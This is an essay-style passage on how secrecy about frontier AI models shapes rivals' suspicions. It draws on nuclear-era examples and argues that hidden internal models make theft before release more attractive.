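Governments sometimes assume the worst about what they can't see. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." In the 1950s, American estimates of the Soviet missile force were too high. China now attracts similar suspicion. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that many people in the American AI community can't believe Beijing is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims, and wonder whether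 its focus on practical applications is a "fake out" for a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

Secrecy can also keep the peace while it lasts, as it did with South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The United States was suspicious enough to embargo nuclear fuel exports to the country, but outsiders did not realise how far the programme had advanced. AI developers can't count on rivals guessing too low, because everyone knows that Anthropic, OpenAI and the leading Chinese companies are working on better models. The companies can hardly hide that these models exist, even if they conceal how good they are. A rival that expects a powerful hidden model will guess at what it can do, and that guess may be more alarming than the truth.

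Secrecy also gives a rival a stronger reason to steal models. AI Frontiers points out that a country trying to reach the front of the field would need to take an internal model before its release, since a copy of a public one would leave it months behind. Such a theft becomes more valuable as a developer's hidden models get further ahead of its public ones.
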